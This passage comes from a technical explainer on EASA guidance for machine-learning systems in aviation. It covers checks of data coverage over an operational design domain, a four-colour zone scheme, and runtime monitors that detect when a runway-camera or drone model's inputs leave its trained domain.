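Werner and colleagues judged that their method fully met eight of the eleven requirements they had drawn from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. One shortfall was that they left the distribution blank for every parameter that was not constant, because the distributions depend on data not yet collected. The table format also can't express dependencies. If one set of flight rules allows a narrower range of a parameter than another, the table can list only the combined range, so it allows combinations that the developer never intended.

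### Counting the cells

Once the ODD is written, the developer has to check that the data covers it. One method EASA suggests is to divide each parameter's range into bands, which turns the ODD into a grid, and then count the data points in each cell.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If every parameter has ten bands, *n* parameters give 10ⁿ cells. The table shows the largest share of these cells that 26,500 test images could cover, which is the number needed in the last section to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point.

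| Parameters | Cells | Largest share covered by 26,500 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2.65% |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 0.03% |

Even these figures hold only if the images are spread as widely as possible, and images from ordinary flights would cluster in common conditions. Narrower bands also make the problem worse, because with six parameters, halving the width of every band multiplies the number of cells by 64.

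Checking parameters two at a time is much easier. Eight parameters form 28 pairs with 100 cells each, or 2,800 cells, and every image fills 28 of them. However, a failure that occurs only with low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach together could go unnoticed even if the images cover every pair.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, try to make the full grid manageable by removing cells that don't need testing. The method has five steps:

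1. Combine closely related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another.
3. Use these dependencies to exclude combinations that are impossible or not critical.
4. Divide the ranges into bands, with narrower bands where a parameter matters more to safety.
5. Compare the remaining cells with the available data and list the empty ones.

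They tested the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five parameters are the difference in altitude (100 bands), the vertical rates of the two aircraft (32 each), the time until they are closest (60) and the previous advice (nine values). Multiplying these counts gives 55,296,000 cells. With so few parameters, the team skipped the first step, and they used bands of equal width for simplicity.

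They treated the previous advice as a single value, since it does not describe the positions of the aircraft, and assumed that the other aircraft stays level. This left 192,000 cells. They then applied two constraints. The first excludes aircraft that are too far apart vertically to come into conflict in the time left. With a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute and a conflict defined as a separation below 100 feet, the largest relevant difference in altitude is:

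*h*ₘₐₓ = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × *t*/60)

Here *h*ₘₐₓ is in feet and *t* is the time left in seconds. With ten seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet. At about 26 seconds or more, the constraint excludes nothing, because the limit reaches the edge of the ODD at 1,500 feet. The second constraint excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together the two constraints reduced the grid by 60%, to 76,416 cells.

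The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. Coverage of the smaller grid was lower, at 2,001 cells or 2.62%. More than two-thirds of the cells with data were therefore in the part of the grid that the team had excluded. Low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations were not designed to cover the ODD, but it shows that a large data set can still leave most of the domain untested. The main practical result is a list of the 74,415 empty cells in the smaller grid, which engineers can use to plan new simulations.

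Stefani and colleagues say the 60% reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination, but that depends on the assumptions. If both aircraft could climb or descend at the maximum rate, the first constraint would stop excluding anything at about 13 seconds instead of 26, so it would remove fewer cells. The second constraint is more questionable. Aircraft that are moving apart may be safe for now, but a faulty system could advise a pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft, and nobody checks for this if those cells are excluded. Fixing two parameters that could affect the system's advice caused a much larger reduction, from 55 million cells to 192,000.

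A cell also counts as covered once it contains one data point, even if the model gave the wrong answer there. The team accepts that coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

### Checking the proportions

A data set can fill every cell and still contain the wrong mixture of conditions. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues propose a way to check the mixture for each parameter. The developer first sets a target distribution, preferably from real operational data. If there is none, the developer can use simulations, then a physically reasonable assumption, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards.

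The next step is to compare the data with the target. EASA mentions the chi-squared test among others, but the team found it unsuitable for large data sets. Suppose that half of all encounters should involve a climbing aircraft and the actual share is 50.1%. At the usual 5% significance level, a data set of 2,000 encounters would pass the test and one of two million would fail, although the mismatch is the same and too small to matter in practice.

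One of the measures they use instead is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which does not grow with the amount of data:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

*P*(*x*) is the target share for each band, and *Q*(*x*) is the band's actual share of the data. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. The team suggests treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but stresses that these are not regulatory limits.

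In the low-sun example from the last section, if low sun should make up 30% of the images but makes up only 1%, the divergence is about 0.78, a clear failure. If it makes up 20%, the divergence is only 0.03, which counts as excellent. But the camera in that example fails far more often in low sun, so its error rate on that test set would be about 4.1%, when the true rate is 6.1%. A general threshold can't account for how much a particular condition affects the model's error rate.

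The method also checks parameters one at a time, so the data could contain the right amount of low sun and the right number of wet runways but never both together. The team relies on the grid to cover combinations, and the developer checks it after the proportions. However, filling empty cells with rare cases changes the proportions again, which is the conflict the MLEAP consortium found. The developer could avoid this by keeping the extra cases in a separate test set.

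### Why images resist description

A few numbers can fully describe an encounter in VerticalCAS, but they can't fully describe an image. Even a picture of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. A grid over pixels would therefore have too many cells to be usable, and most of them would contain meaningless noise.

Developers instead describe the scene in the image. *LARD* is a public collection of runway images for training landing systems. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes a version whose creators chose camera positions and angles at random within the ranges of an ODD. They planned roughly 147,000 images, with 30 of each of about 980 runways from each of five image sources. They then removed faulty images, including views from inside a hillside and runways with badly degraded markings, which left about 110,000. Removing these images may have made the collection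 less representative, because airports near high ground probably lost more images than others.

Checking images against a written ODD can reveal problems in the data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the original LARD collection (64%) were inside an ODD that required, among other things, the whole runway to be visible.

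Such checks work for geometry because the developer knows where the virtual camera was, but they are much less useful for everything else in the picture. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background, and that checking only simple properties such as brightness may be too shallow. A developer could list fields, forests, towns and water as background types and still leave out the solar farm. With images, some features that affect the model will nearly always be missing from the ODD, so novelties are likely.

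EASA describes one alternative, a function that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the intended distribution. It should give suitable data a high probability and unsuitable data a low one. This avoids listing every feature, but the developer needs examples of unsuitable data to check the function. Those examples may not include the kind that later causes trouble. If the function is itself a trained model, it needs its own assurance.

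### An ODD inferred from data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the usual order and derive the ODD from data already collected. Each recorded data point has an "affinity" of 1 at its own position, which falls towards 0 with distance along a bell-shaped curve. The curve is wider where the data points are close together. For any new point *x*, the method combines the affinities *αᵢ*(*x*) from all the recorded points:

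*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*))(1 − *α*₂(*x*)) … (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

If two recorded points give affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give affinities near zero, the total is about 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new point is inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using held-back data, so that it wrongly excludes no more than an agreed share of similar data. If the developer has examples of conditions that do not belong in the ODD, the method narrows the nearby curves until those examples fall outside.

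The team applied the method to a collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded points for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. They compared the results with the known ODDs, using a million validation points for each. When the method placed a point inside the ODD, it was right more than 99% of the time. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10% of ordinary data, it recognised only 59% of the points inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The recordings contained no points in large parts of the domain. Half of the validation points were deliberately close to recorded ones, so the share recognised across the whole domain is probably lower.

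A simpler way to infer an ODD is to draw a convex hull, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data. A hull encloses any gaps in the data, so when the team removed one region from the vertical ODD, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. The new method accepted 4%, and about 0.6% once it had examples of excluded points. The new method was less reliable in a test with five parameters and sparse data. At a fixed threshold, the inferred and true domains overlapped by at most 3% with the standard rule for the width of the curves, but by up to 59% with another setting.

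An inferred ODD can capture dependencies that no expert would think to write down, and the same data always produces the same ODD. Affinity also falls gradually, which Christensen and colleagues suggest could support graded warnings before a system leaves its domain, an idea similar to the coloured zones.

However, the method finds where data is plentiful, not where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions if they appear in the recordings and leaves out safe ones that do not. Its result is an estimate of the trained domain, the part of the input space that the data covers well. If a developer declared this region as the ODD, checking coverage would be circular, because the data would appear almost complete however little of the intended operation it included. An ODD written in advance gives the developer something independent to measure the data against. It is also easier than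 a formula with 622,110 terms to turn into instructions for pilots, such as a limit on visibility.

It therefore makes more sense to use the inferred region to check a written ODD. Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert knowledge. Where the written ODD extends beyond the inferred region, the developer needs more data or a narrower claim. Recorded conditions outside the written ODD, such as the cargo aircraft exceeding Mach 0.4, may point to a missing requirement. Werner and colleagues found EASA's guidance unclear on whether a developer may specify an ODD from data, and assumed that the ODD has to come from the system's requirements.

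## What do the green, yellow, orange and red zones mean, and where do they come from?

A written ODD classes conditions as either inside or outside, which is crude for a camera whose performance probably declines gradually as visibility gets worse. Four colours would give pilots and engineers a finer scale, but it is useful only if everyone agrees where each colour starts and what should happen there.

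### An uncertain origin

It is unclear who first proposed the four colours. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA does not mention coloured zones when it introduces the OD and ODD, explains the safety assessment or sets out the data requirements. Neither the contents list of Issue 2 nor that of the draft EASA published beforehand has an entry for such a grading.

The MLEAP consortium used something closer to a four-step scale. Slides on the project from EASA (2024) show a nominal case, a variation of it, an adversarial case and "a non-existent case" to illustrate how hard it is to maintain a model's performance across an ODD. The text of the slides doesn't assign colours to these steps. The steps also aren't in order of distance, since an adversarial image can be well inside every declared range and still cause an error. Like the consortium's final report, the slides do not bind EASA.

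The colours may come from a diagram, a talk or another document, so EASA may have used them. But until someone identifies the source, developers have no official definition to rely on. It is safest to treat the colours as an interpretation of EASA's guidance, which distinguishes between inputs inside the ODD, outside the ODD and outside the OD.

### EASA's expectations inside and outside the domains

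Under Objective SA-01 in Issue 2, the developer should assess the system's safety and address the particular problems that machine learning brings. One of EASA's nine suggested means of compliance, SA-01-3, covers inputs from outside the OD or ODD. The model may receive such inputs because a sensor fails or reaches its limits, or because the conditions of use have changed since the developer described them. The developer analyses these inputs during design, before writing the safety requirements, so that those requirements can include any backup functions.

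Inside the ODD, EASA expects the model to perform as well as the developer has shown it can. Outside the ODD, the constituent needs functions that "continue to deliver the intended behaviour". Nobody has shown that the model's output is reliable there, so another part of the constituent or the wider system has to take over the model's job. Outside the OD, the system can't perform its intended function. EASA expects monitoring, alerts and procedures there that keep the operation safe without the system.

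All of this depends on detecting that an input has crossed a boundary, which is much harder with images than with a few numbers.

EASA's wording concerns input data, which may not match the conditions around the aircraft. If condensation forms on the camera lens on a clear day, the weather is well within the OD, but the images may be too blurred for the ODD. Any colour should therefore depend on the input data as well as on where and when the aircraft is flying.

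### Fitting four colours to two boundaries

If the ODD lies inside the OD, their two boundaries create three zones. A fourth zone requires another division, and the obvious place for it is inside the ODD:

| Zone | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Inside the ODD, where the data coverage is good | Use the model normally |
| Yellow | Inside the ODD, but near its edge or where the coverage is thin | Use the model with extra checks |
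| Orange | Outside the ODD but inside the OD | Replace the model with another function |
| Red | Outside the OD | Alert the user and follow a procedure that doesn't need the system |

The responses for green, orange and red follow SA-01-3 fairly closely, but the yellow zone is an addition. EASA gives it some support by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and collecting more data cannot remove all of it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, either because the model has not seen data from the whole ODD or because the ODD itself needs refining. Suitable new data can reduce this second kind. A yellow zone could mark the parts of the ODD where epistemic uncertainty is highest.

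However, EASA expects developers to deal with epistemic uncertainty through the learning assurance objectives, before the system enters service. On a strict reading, a company with too little data for part of its ODD should collect more or narrow the ODD. A yellow zone in the finished product would then be a sign of unfinished work. A company could also abuse the yellow zone by declaring a wide ODD and colouring the parts with too little data yellow.

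However, no real data set covers every part of an ODD equally well. EASA also lets developers restrict a system's use where errors cluster, so it already accepts that parts of an ODD may need different treatment. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a yellow zone only where the developer has met the coverage requirement by a small margin.

It is still unclear how much coverage is enough for green. The definition of completeness in EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023) requires only that the data "sufficiently covers the entire space" of the ODD, without giving a number. Stefani and colleagues similarly say that the way to turn EASA's objectives into a usable engineering process is "only loosely defined". Each developer would have to choose and justify a threshold, so two companies could grade the same coverage differently, one as yellow and the other as green.

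The yellow zone also combines two situations that can occur separately. A company might collect thousands of images at the lowest visibility in its ODD, and so cover that edge very well. It might also have a gap in the middle of the ODD, for instance because it flew all its data-gathering flights in the early morning or at midday.

Where coverage is thin, the main concern is that the model may be wrong, so an independent check of its output would help. Near an edge of the ODD, the model may be working correctly, but conditions could soon move outside it. If the ODD's minimum visibility is 1,500 metres and visibility is 1,600 metres and falling by 100 metres a minute, the pilot has about a minute to prepare for the change to another function.

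Measurement error matters near an edge too. If the visibility reading is 1,550 metres and could be off by 100 metres either way, the true value may be below the limit. The yellow band at an edge should be at least as wide as this error.

A zone can change from one moment to the next, unlike the other gradings in EASA's framework. EASA describes the AI Level as static because it reflects the most authority the system can ever have. The developer sets the assurance level during design. A runway display that enters the orange zone therefore keeps the same AI Level and assurance level, even though the model no longer supplies the position.

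### Another way to arrive at four zones

Kaakai and colleagues come closest to a published version of such a grading, although they don't use colours. Their separate ODDs for the model and the constituent, together with the OD of the whole system, give three boundaries and therefore four zones, without any need to decide what counts as thin coverage. In their take-off example, they could look like this:

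| Position | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model's ODD | Mach 0.2 at 5,000 feet | Use the model, monitor its output and look for drift in the data |
| Outside the model's ODD but inside the constituent's | Mach 0.2 at −500 feet | Keep the input away from the model and let the rest of the constituent handle it |
| Outside the constituent's ODD but inside the OD | Mach 0.45 at 5,000 feet, as with a heavy cargo aircraft | Keep the input away from the constituent and switch to another function in the subsystem |
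| Outside the OD | A speed and altitude outside the flight envelope | None specified, but flight here is usually dangerous |

This scheme has sharper boundaries than one based on coverage, but it requires different responses. The system must not use the model in the second zone, whereas in the coverage scheme's yellow zone the model keeps working with extra checks. Two engineers using different schemes could therefore both call a zone "yellow" and give opposite instructions for the same flight.

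The coverage version stays closer to EASA's guidance, which defines an ODD for the constituent but not a separate one for the model. It also gives some warning before the model stops being used. The version with three boundaries is more cautious and may be better where the developer already knows the data is inadequate, as with take-offs below sea level.

Kaakai and colleagues also consider problems well inside the domain, where the model may perform badly on particular inputs it was trained on, or in a small region where it has not generalised well. They suggest detecting these cases and switching to another function, so a system in the green zone may sometimes need the response for orange.

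### Four approaches to a runway

Suppose the runway camera has only two operating parameters, visibility and the height of the sun above the horizon. The ranges below are invented.

| Region | Visibility | Height of the sun |
|---|---|---|
| OD | At least 800 m | At least 0° |
| ODD | At least 1,500 m | At least 5° |
| Well-covered part of the ODD | At least 3,000 m | At least 15° |

Each parameter gets a colour, and the flight takes the worse of the two. Four flights could then look like this:

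| Flight | Visibility | Sun | Zone | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 m | 40° | Green | Show the camera's runway position |
| B | 6,000 m | 8° | Yellow | Show the position, compare it with another source and record the images |
| C | 1,200 m | 30° | Orange | Stop using the model and show a position from satellite navigation |
| D | 600 m | 30° | Red | Alert the pilot, who abandons the approach or uses a suitable landing aid that doesn't depend on the camera |

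Flight A is green on both parameters, but the ODD may leave out something important, such as the solar farm in the last section. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a system can sometimes detect the effects of such an omission even when it can't detect the cause. A monitor could reject a physically impossible runway position, such as one behind the aircraft, but it would not catch a believable position on the solar farm.

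On flight B, the low sun may cause glare that was rare in the training images. The comparison with another source protects this flight, and the recorded images can help the company improve later versions. Under objectives SA-02 and SA-03, EASA already expects developers to record data in service and set thresholds for checking their assumptions about the ODD. If the company expected 2% of approaches to be yellow and found that 15% were, it would need to investigate even if the camera made no errors, because the flights would no longer resemble the mix of conditions behind its test results.

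Flight C raises a question about what EASA means by "intended behaviour". It may mean that the pilot must still receive a runway position, which the company could calculate from satellite navigation and a database of runways. Or it may mean only that the system must not show a wrong position, in which case it could display a message that the function is unavailable. EASA's statement that the system can't perform its function outside the OD suggests that it should still be able to perform it inside the OD.

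The stronger reading also makes more sense for the pilot. If the OD extends down to 800 metres, pilots will expect to be able to use the system in that visibility. If all the system can do below 1,500 metres is switch itself off, the company should raise the OD limit to 1,500 metres, which would make Flight C red. If the system steers the aircraft, a sudden switch-off could be dangerous, so the company would also need to plan how to hand control back to the pilot.

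On flight D, the satellite position may still be accurate, but that is not enough reason to keep showing it, because the company has not designed the whole system for use in 600 metres of visibility. For example, the pilot might have too little time to notice an error after seeing the real runway. The safe response depends on the pilot's procedures and the aircraft's other equipment, so EASA asks for more than another way to calculate the position.

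Taking the worse of two colours can also hide gaps in the data for combinations of conditions. Imagine a fifth flight with 3,200 metres of visibility and the sun at 16°, which counts as green. Suppose the company has 26,500 images, of which 10% have visibility between 3,000 and 4,000 metres and 10% have the sun between 15° and 20°. If the two conditions were independent, about 265 images would show both. But if all the hazy images came from midday flights, none would. The company needs to check the coverage of combinations before it colours them green.

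The colours could cause confusion in a cockpit, because pilots already associate red with warnings that need immediate action, and amber or yellow with cautions. Yellow and orange could both look like a caution, although the system uses the model in only one of them. The four colours may therefore suit engineers better than pilots, who mainly need to know whether they can use the runway position and where it comes from.

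### When the zones are out of order

This example is simple because the ODD is entirely inside the OD, which is not always the case. In the earlier example of approach angles, the OD ran from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees and the ODD from 2 to 4. If the company adds this parameter to the two above, a flight at 3.8 degrees in good weather is inside the ODD but outside the OD.

Two boundaries can produce four combinations, and the colour scale has no place for one of them:

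| | Inside the OD | Outside the OD |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | Green or yellow | No obvious colour |
| **Outside the ODD** | Orange | Red |

For this approach, the model should still perform as expected, because the input is inside its ODD. But EASA also says that the system can't perform its intended function outside the OD. If the approach steepens from 3.4 to 3.8 degrees, the flight goes from green or yellow to red without passing through orange. If it steepens beyond 4 degrees, it also leaves the ODD, but the zone stays red.

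The simplest rule is to let the OD take priority and call the flight red. Even if the camera finds the runway accurately, the rest of the system, including the display and the pilot's procedures, may not be suitable for such a steep approach. But red would then no longer mean that the model is far from its trained domain. The rule could also lead a designer to remove an accurate runway position just when the pilot is dealing with an unusual approach. It might be better to alert the pilot but keep the position on the display, if the safety assessment supports this.

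EASA treats an ODD range that exceeds the OD range as exceptional, whereas Kaakai and colleagues list it as one of three options: an ODD can be smaller than the OD, the same size, or larger to make the system more robust. When the two are the same size, there is no orange zone. A flight that leaves the ODD goes directly to red, with no range of conditions in which another function can take over before the whole system reaches its limit.

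Parameters that appear only in the ODD, such as image blur, cause a different problem. The OD sets no limit on blur, so no amount of it can put a flight outside the OD. A black image from a broken camera would therefore be orange if the weather and the approach were normal, while Flight D would be red even though its camera might still show part of the runway. Satellite navigation may be an adequate replacement when the image is black, but another function that uses the same camera would not be.

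A developer could avoid these problems by recording separate results for the ODD and the OD. The ODD result would show whether evidence supports using the model, and the OD result would show whether the company designed the whole system for these conditions. A display could still summarise both with a single colour, as long as the system used the separate results to choose its response.

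## How can a system tell in operation how far it is from its trained domain?

In the four example flights, the visibility and the height of the sun were known, but a real system has to determine such conditions during the approach. It also has to detect unfamiliar images that no declared parameter describes. These tasks take two kinds of runtime monitor, which are functions that check during operation whether the system is still within its limits. A condition monitor compares named quantities, such as altitude or visibility, with their declared ranges, while a data monitor compares the input itself with the training data. EASA's Objective EXP-05 points to both, because it calls for checks on the range and distribution of the inputs.

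### Checking named conditions

A condition monitor is simple in principle, since the ODD already contains the limits. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues (2024) automated the conversion of these limits into a monitor. An engineer enters the parameters and limits in a modelling tool, which exports them as a structured text file. A second program turns each limit into a trigger, a rule that reports a violation when a measured value crosses that limit. If a drone's altitude range is 20 to 50 metres, one trigger covers values below 20 and another covers values above 50. Engineers can add warning limits inside the range. The distance to a limit is easy to understand. For example, a drone at 48 metres is two metres below its upper limit.

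Measuring conditions can be harder than writing the rules for them. Torens and colleagues mention cobblestones, which are easy to include in an ODD for road vehicles but hard for a sensor to distinguish from concrete. For the runway camera, the visibility reading might come from an airport weather report that is half an hour old. A condition monitor also checks only the conditions listed in the ODD, so it would miss the solar farm.

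### Measuring distance from the training data

To build a data monitor, the developer first chooses features, which are numbers that summarise an input. Each image then becomes a point in a "feature space" with one dimension per feature. The features could be simple properties, such as brightness or the number of edges, or values from one of the network's inner layers, which depend more on what the image shows. The choice of features limits what the monitor can detect. If the solar farm leaves the image's brightness and number of edges within their usual ranges, a monitor that uses only those two features will miss it.

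Inner layers have a drawback too. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that an unusual value there may come from either an unusual image or the network misreading an ordinary one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check on inner values. The monitor would discard a runway position if the internal features the model normally relies on were absent, even if the image looked normal and the model was confident.

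Next, the developer needs a score for how far a new point is from the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

*d* = √((*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*))

Here *x* is the list of features for the new image and *m* is the average of the training images. *S* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations between the new image and the average.

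The Mahalanobis distance has an advantage over ordinary distance when features are correlated. Suppose brighter training images usually contain more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. One new image is two standard deviations above average in both brightness and edges. Another is two above in brightness but two below in edges, perhaps because the lens is dirty on a sunny day. Separate checks on each feature would give the same result for both images, and the ordinary distance is 2.8 standard deviations for both. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first and 6.3 for the second.

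However, this formula treats the training data as one cloud around an average, which can hide a gap. If half the training images have the sun at 10° and half at 50°, the average is 30°. An image with the sun at 30° gets a distance of zero, although the model has never seen one like it. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by comparing the new image with each training image *xᵢ* and keeping the smallest result:

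*d*(*x*) = minᵢ ‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖

In this example it would be 20°. Developers often use the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest image instead, so that one odd training image can't make nearby inputs look familiar. The drawback is that the aircraft's computer has to store and search the features of many training images, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only *m* and *S*.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold using held-out images from inside the domain. If 99% of them score below the threshold, about 1% of similar images in service will cause a false alarm. The held-out images should show different runways from the training images. Neighbouring frames from the same approaches would have unrealistically small nearest-neighbour distances, so the threshold would be too low and an ordinary new runway could set off the alarm.

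This procedure shows roughly where the familiar region ends, but not where to put a second boundary, such as one between orange and red, because hardly any held-out images lie beyond the first.

Scores from different models are not comparable either. For bell-shaped data with *n* features, a typical Mahalanobis distance is about √*n*, so it is about 2 with four features and 20 with 400. A score of 10 would be extremely high with four features, but lower than almost any training image's score with 400. Two networks with the same number of features also arrange images differently because their weights differ, so a developer who retrains the network that supplies the features has to set the threshold again. Converting scores to percentiles of the held-out data puts familiar images on a common scale, but every image that scores above the highest held-out score is then at 100%, so percentiles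 can't grade how far beyond the held-out data an image is.

### The discriminator in the Daedalean reports

EASA's idea of a function that estimates whether data comes from the intended distribution dates from its first joint report with Daedalean, which called it a "distribution discriminator". In the second report, Cima and colleagues explain how a discriminator could work with images. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and many statistical tests work poorly with so many dimensions. The discriminator therefore maps each image to a much shorter list of numbers and tests those.

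If the shortened data has the wrong distribution, so does the original data, but the original may still be wrong when the shortened data looks right, because the mapping may have discarded whatever was unusual. A good result deserves more weight when the shortened data preserves more of the image.

The simplest short list consists of declared parameters and image properties, which engineers can understand but have to choose themselves. An alternative is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. It is trained only on the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that a new image differs from them. An autoencoder can capture patterns that nobody thought to list, and developers can measure how well it reconstructs test images, but they may not know what the numbers in the middle layer mean or how those numbers should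 be distributed.

Cima and colleagues also warn about correcting images before checking them, because software can brighten a dark image to a normal average without restoring the missing detail. Averages over a whole image can also hide local problems. In one of their pictures, a helicopter occupies a single pixel out of 12 million, so glare in a small area could hide it while barely changing the average brightness. They suggest calculating properties such as brightness separately for different parts of the image.

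### Other methods and their limits

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed a much wider range of methods at the University of York. They distinguish "filters", which use features of the model itself, from "wrappers", which add a separate algorithm around it. A filter is efficient, but its performance is tied to the model's. A wrapper is more independent and usually needs extra computing. The main types of score are:

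| Score | What it measures | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far the input is from the training data | Often scales poorly to large data sets with many features |
| Density | How much training data lies around the input | Often relies on assumptions about the shape of the data |
| Reconstruction | How badly an autoencoder rebuilds the input | Less accurate near the edge of the distribution |
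| Confidence | How strongly the model favours its answer | Networks can be very confident about unfamiliar inputs |
| Disagreement | How much several models differ | Requires running several models |

In one comparison cited in the review, no method performed best on every data set and model. The best overall was one of the simplest, which uses the highest probability that the network gives to any answer.

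Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones are the hardest to detect. A motorway can have much the same shape and texture as a runway, so its features may be close to those of the training images although its meaning is quite different. A monitor can also raise an alarm about an unfamiliar input that is not unsafe. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but a general-purpose monitor may flag every image there.

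Some changes can't be detected from a single frame. For example, one image with low sun is unremarkable, and only a check on a month's data could reveal that low sun has become far more common than in the test images. The review therefore recommends monitoring over several time scales.

Speed matters too, since a camera taking 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. Very few papers in the review report how long their methods take, and fewer still consider the worst-case time, which a safety assessment needs.

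### DLR's flight test

DLR tried both kinds of monitor on a system for air taxis, which must not land while people are on the landing pad. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe the test, which took place in October 2022. A six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins stood in for people. A neural network looked for the mannequins in pictures from a downward-facing camera. The team deliberately flew both inside and outside the ODD:

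| Parameter | OD | ODD | Planned test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | 10 to 80 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | 5 or 15 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° | Vertical, or tilted 45° forwards or backwards |

The condition monitor checked these three parameters and the drone's position. Satellite navigation gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so to get the drone's altitude above the ground, the software had to subtract the terrain height stored in a map. The position monitor marked the flight path green inside the permitted area, orange near its boundary and red outside. Orange here is like the yellow zone in the four-colour scheme, because the drone was still within its limits.

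The drone took 6,993 images on twelve flights. The team picked 587 at random and labelled them by hand, marking 684 objects for the network to find. They then measured precision, the share of the network's detections that were correct, and recall, the share of the labelled objects that it found:

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

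The large difference suggests that these limits were worth monitoring. The scores rose because the team left out images in which the network performed badly, not because the monitor helped it find more people. A pilot would still need another way to check the landing pad in those conditions. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the objects, and missing a person is the more dangerous error here. Some of the flights were also far outside the limits, so the overall figures provide little information about performance just beyond them.

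The team's data monitor measured brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). On the last flight, they put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge score was at most 0.01 with the tape, compared with at least 0.1 on the comparison flights, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups.

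That result may not extend to other kinds of blur. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a monitor with the same four properties, applied to 2,212 synthetic runway images. The monitor rejected 19% of the original images. When the researchers blurred the images as if the lens were out of focus, it rejected 34% at the mildest setting and all of them at the next. With an effect resembling frosted glass, it rejected only about 19 to 20% at the two milder settings, so it essentially failed to detect the blur.

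### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can have good error rates and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 is outside the domain, and that a monitor flags 95% of those frames but also 5% of the frames inside. In 100,000 frames, the results would be:

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

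Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are true. At 30 frames a second, there would be about three false alarms every two seconds. Detecting every frame outside the domain would still leave the share of true alarms at about 2%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

The share of alarms that are true also depends on how often the system leaves its domain. With the same monitor, 68% of alarms would be true if 10% of frames were outside the domain, and 95% would be true in a test with equal numbers of frames inside and outside. A company could therefore report a good result from a balanced test and then find the monitor unusable in service.

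*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests a combination of a condition monitor, the monitor of image properties and one that examines values inside the network. The network made errors on 20% of the original images, and the three monitors together rejected about half of those. They also raised false alarms, rejecting correctly handled images that made up 31% of the whole test set. The researchers consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

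Some of those rejections were correct, because the test set included images from outside the ODD, and a condition monitor should reject these even if the network gets them right. A developer needs to decide whether "false alarm" means rejecting an input from inside the domain or rejecting one the model got right, because the two definitions can give very different rates. Either kind may be a nuisance to a pilot. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms lead operators to distrust a monitor.

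### Averaging and separate thresholds

One remedy is to raise an alarm only when at least five of the last ten frames are flagged. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, a rate of 5% per frame would fall to about 0.006%, while ten frames in a row outside the domain would almost certainly trigger the alarm. At 30 frames a second, the delay would be about a sixth of a second. The system would usually miss departures from the domain lasting four frames or fewer.

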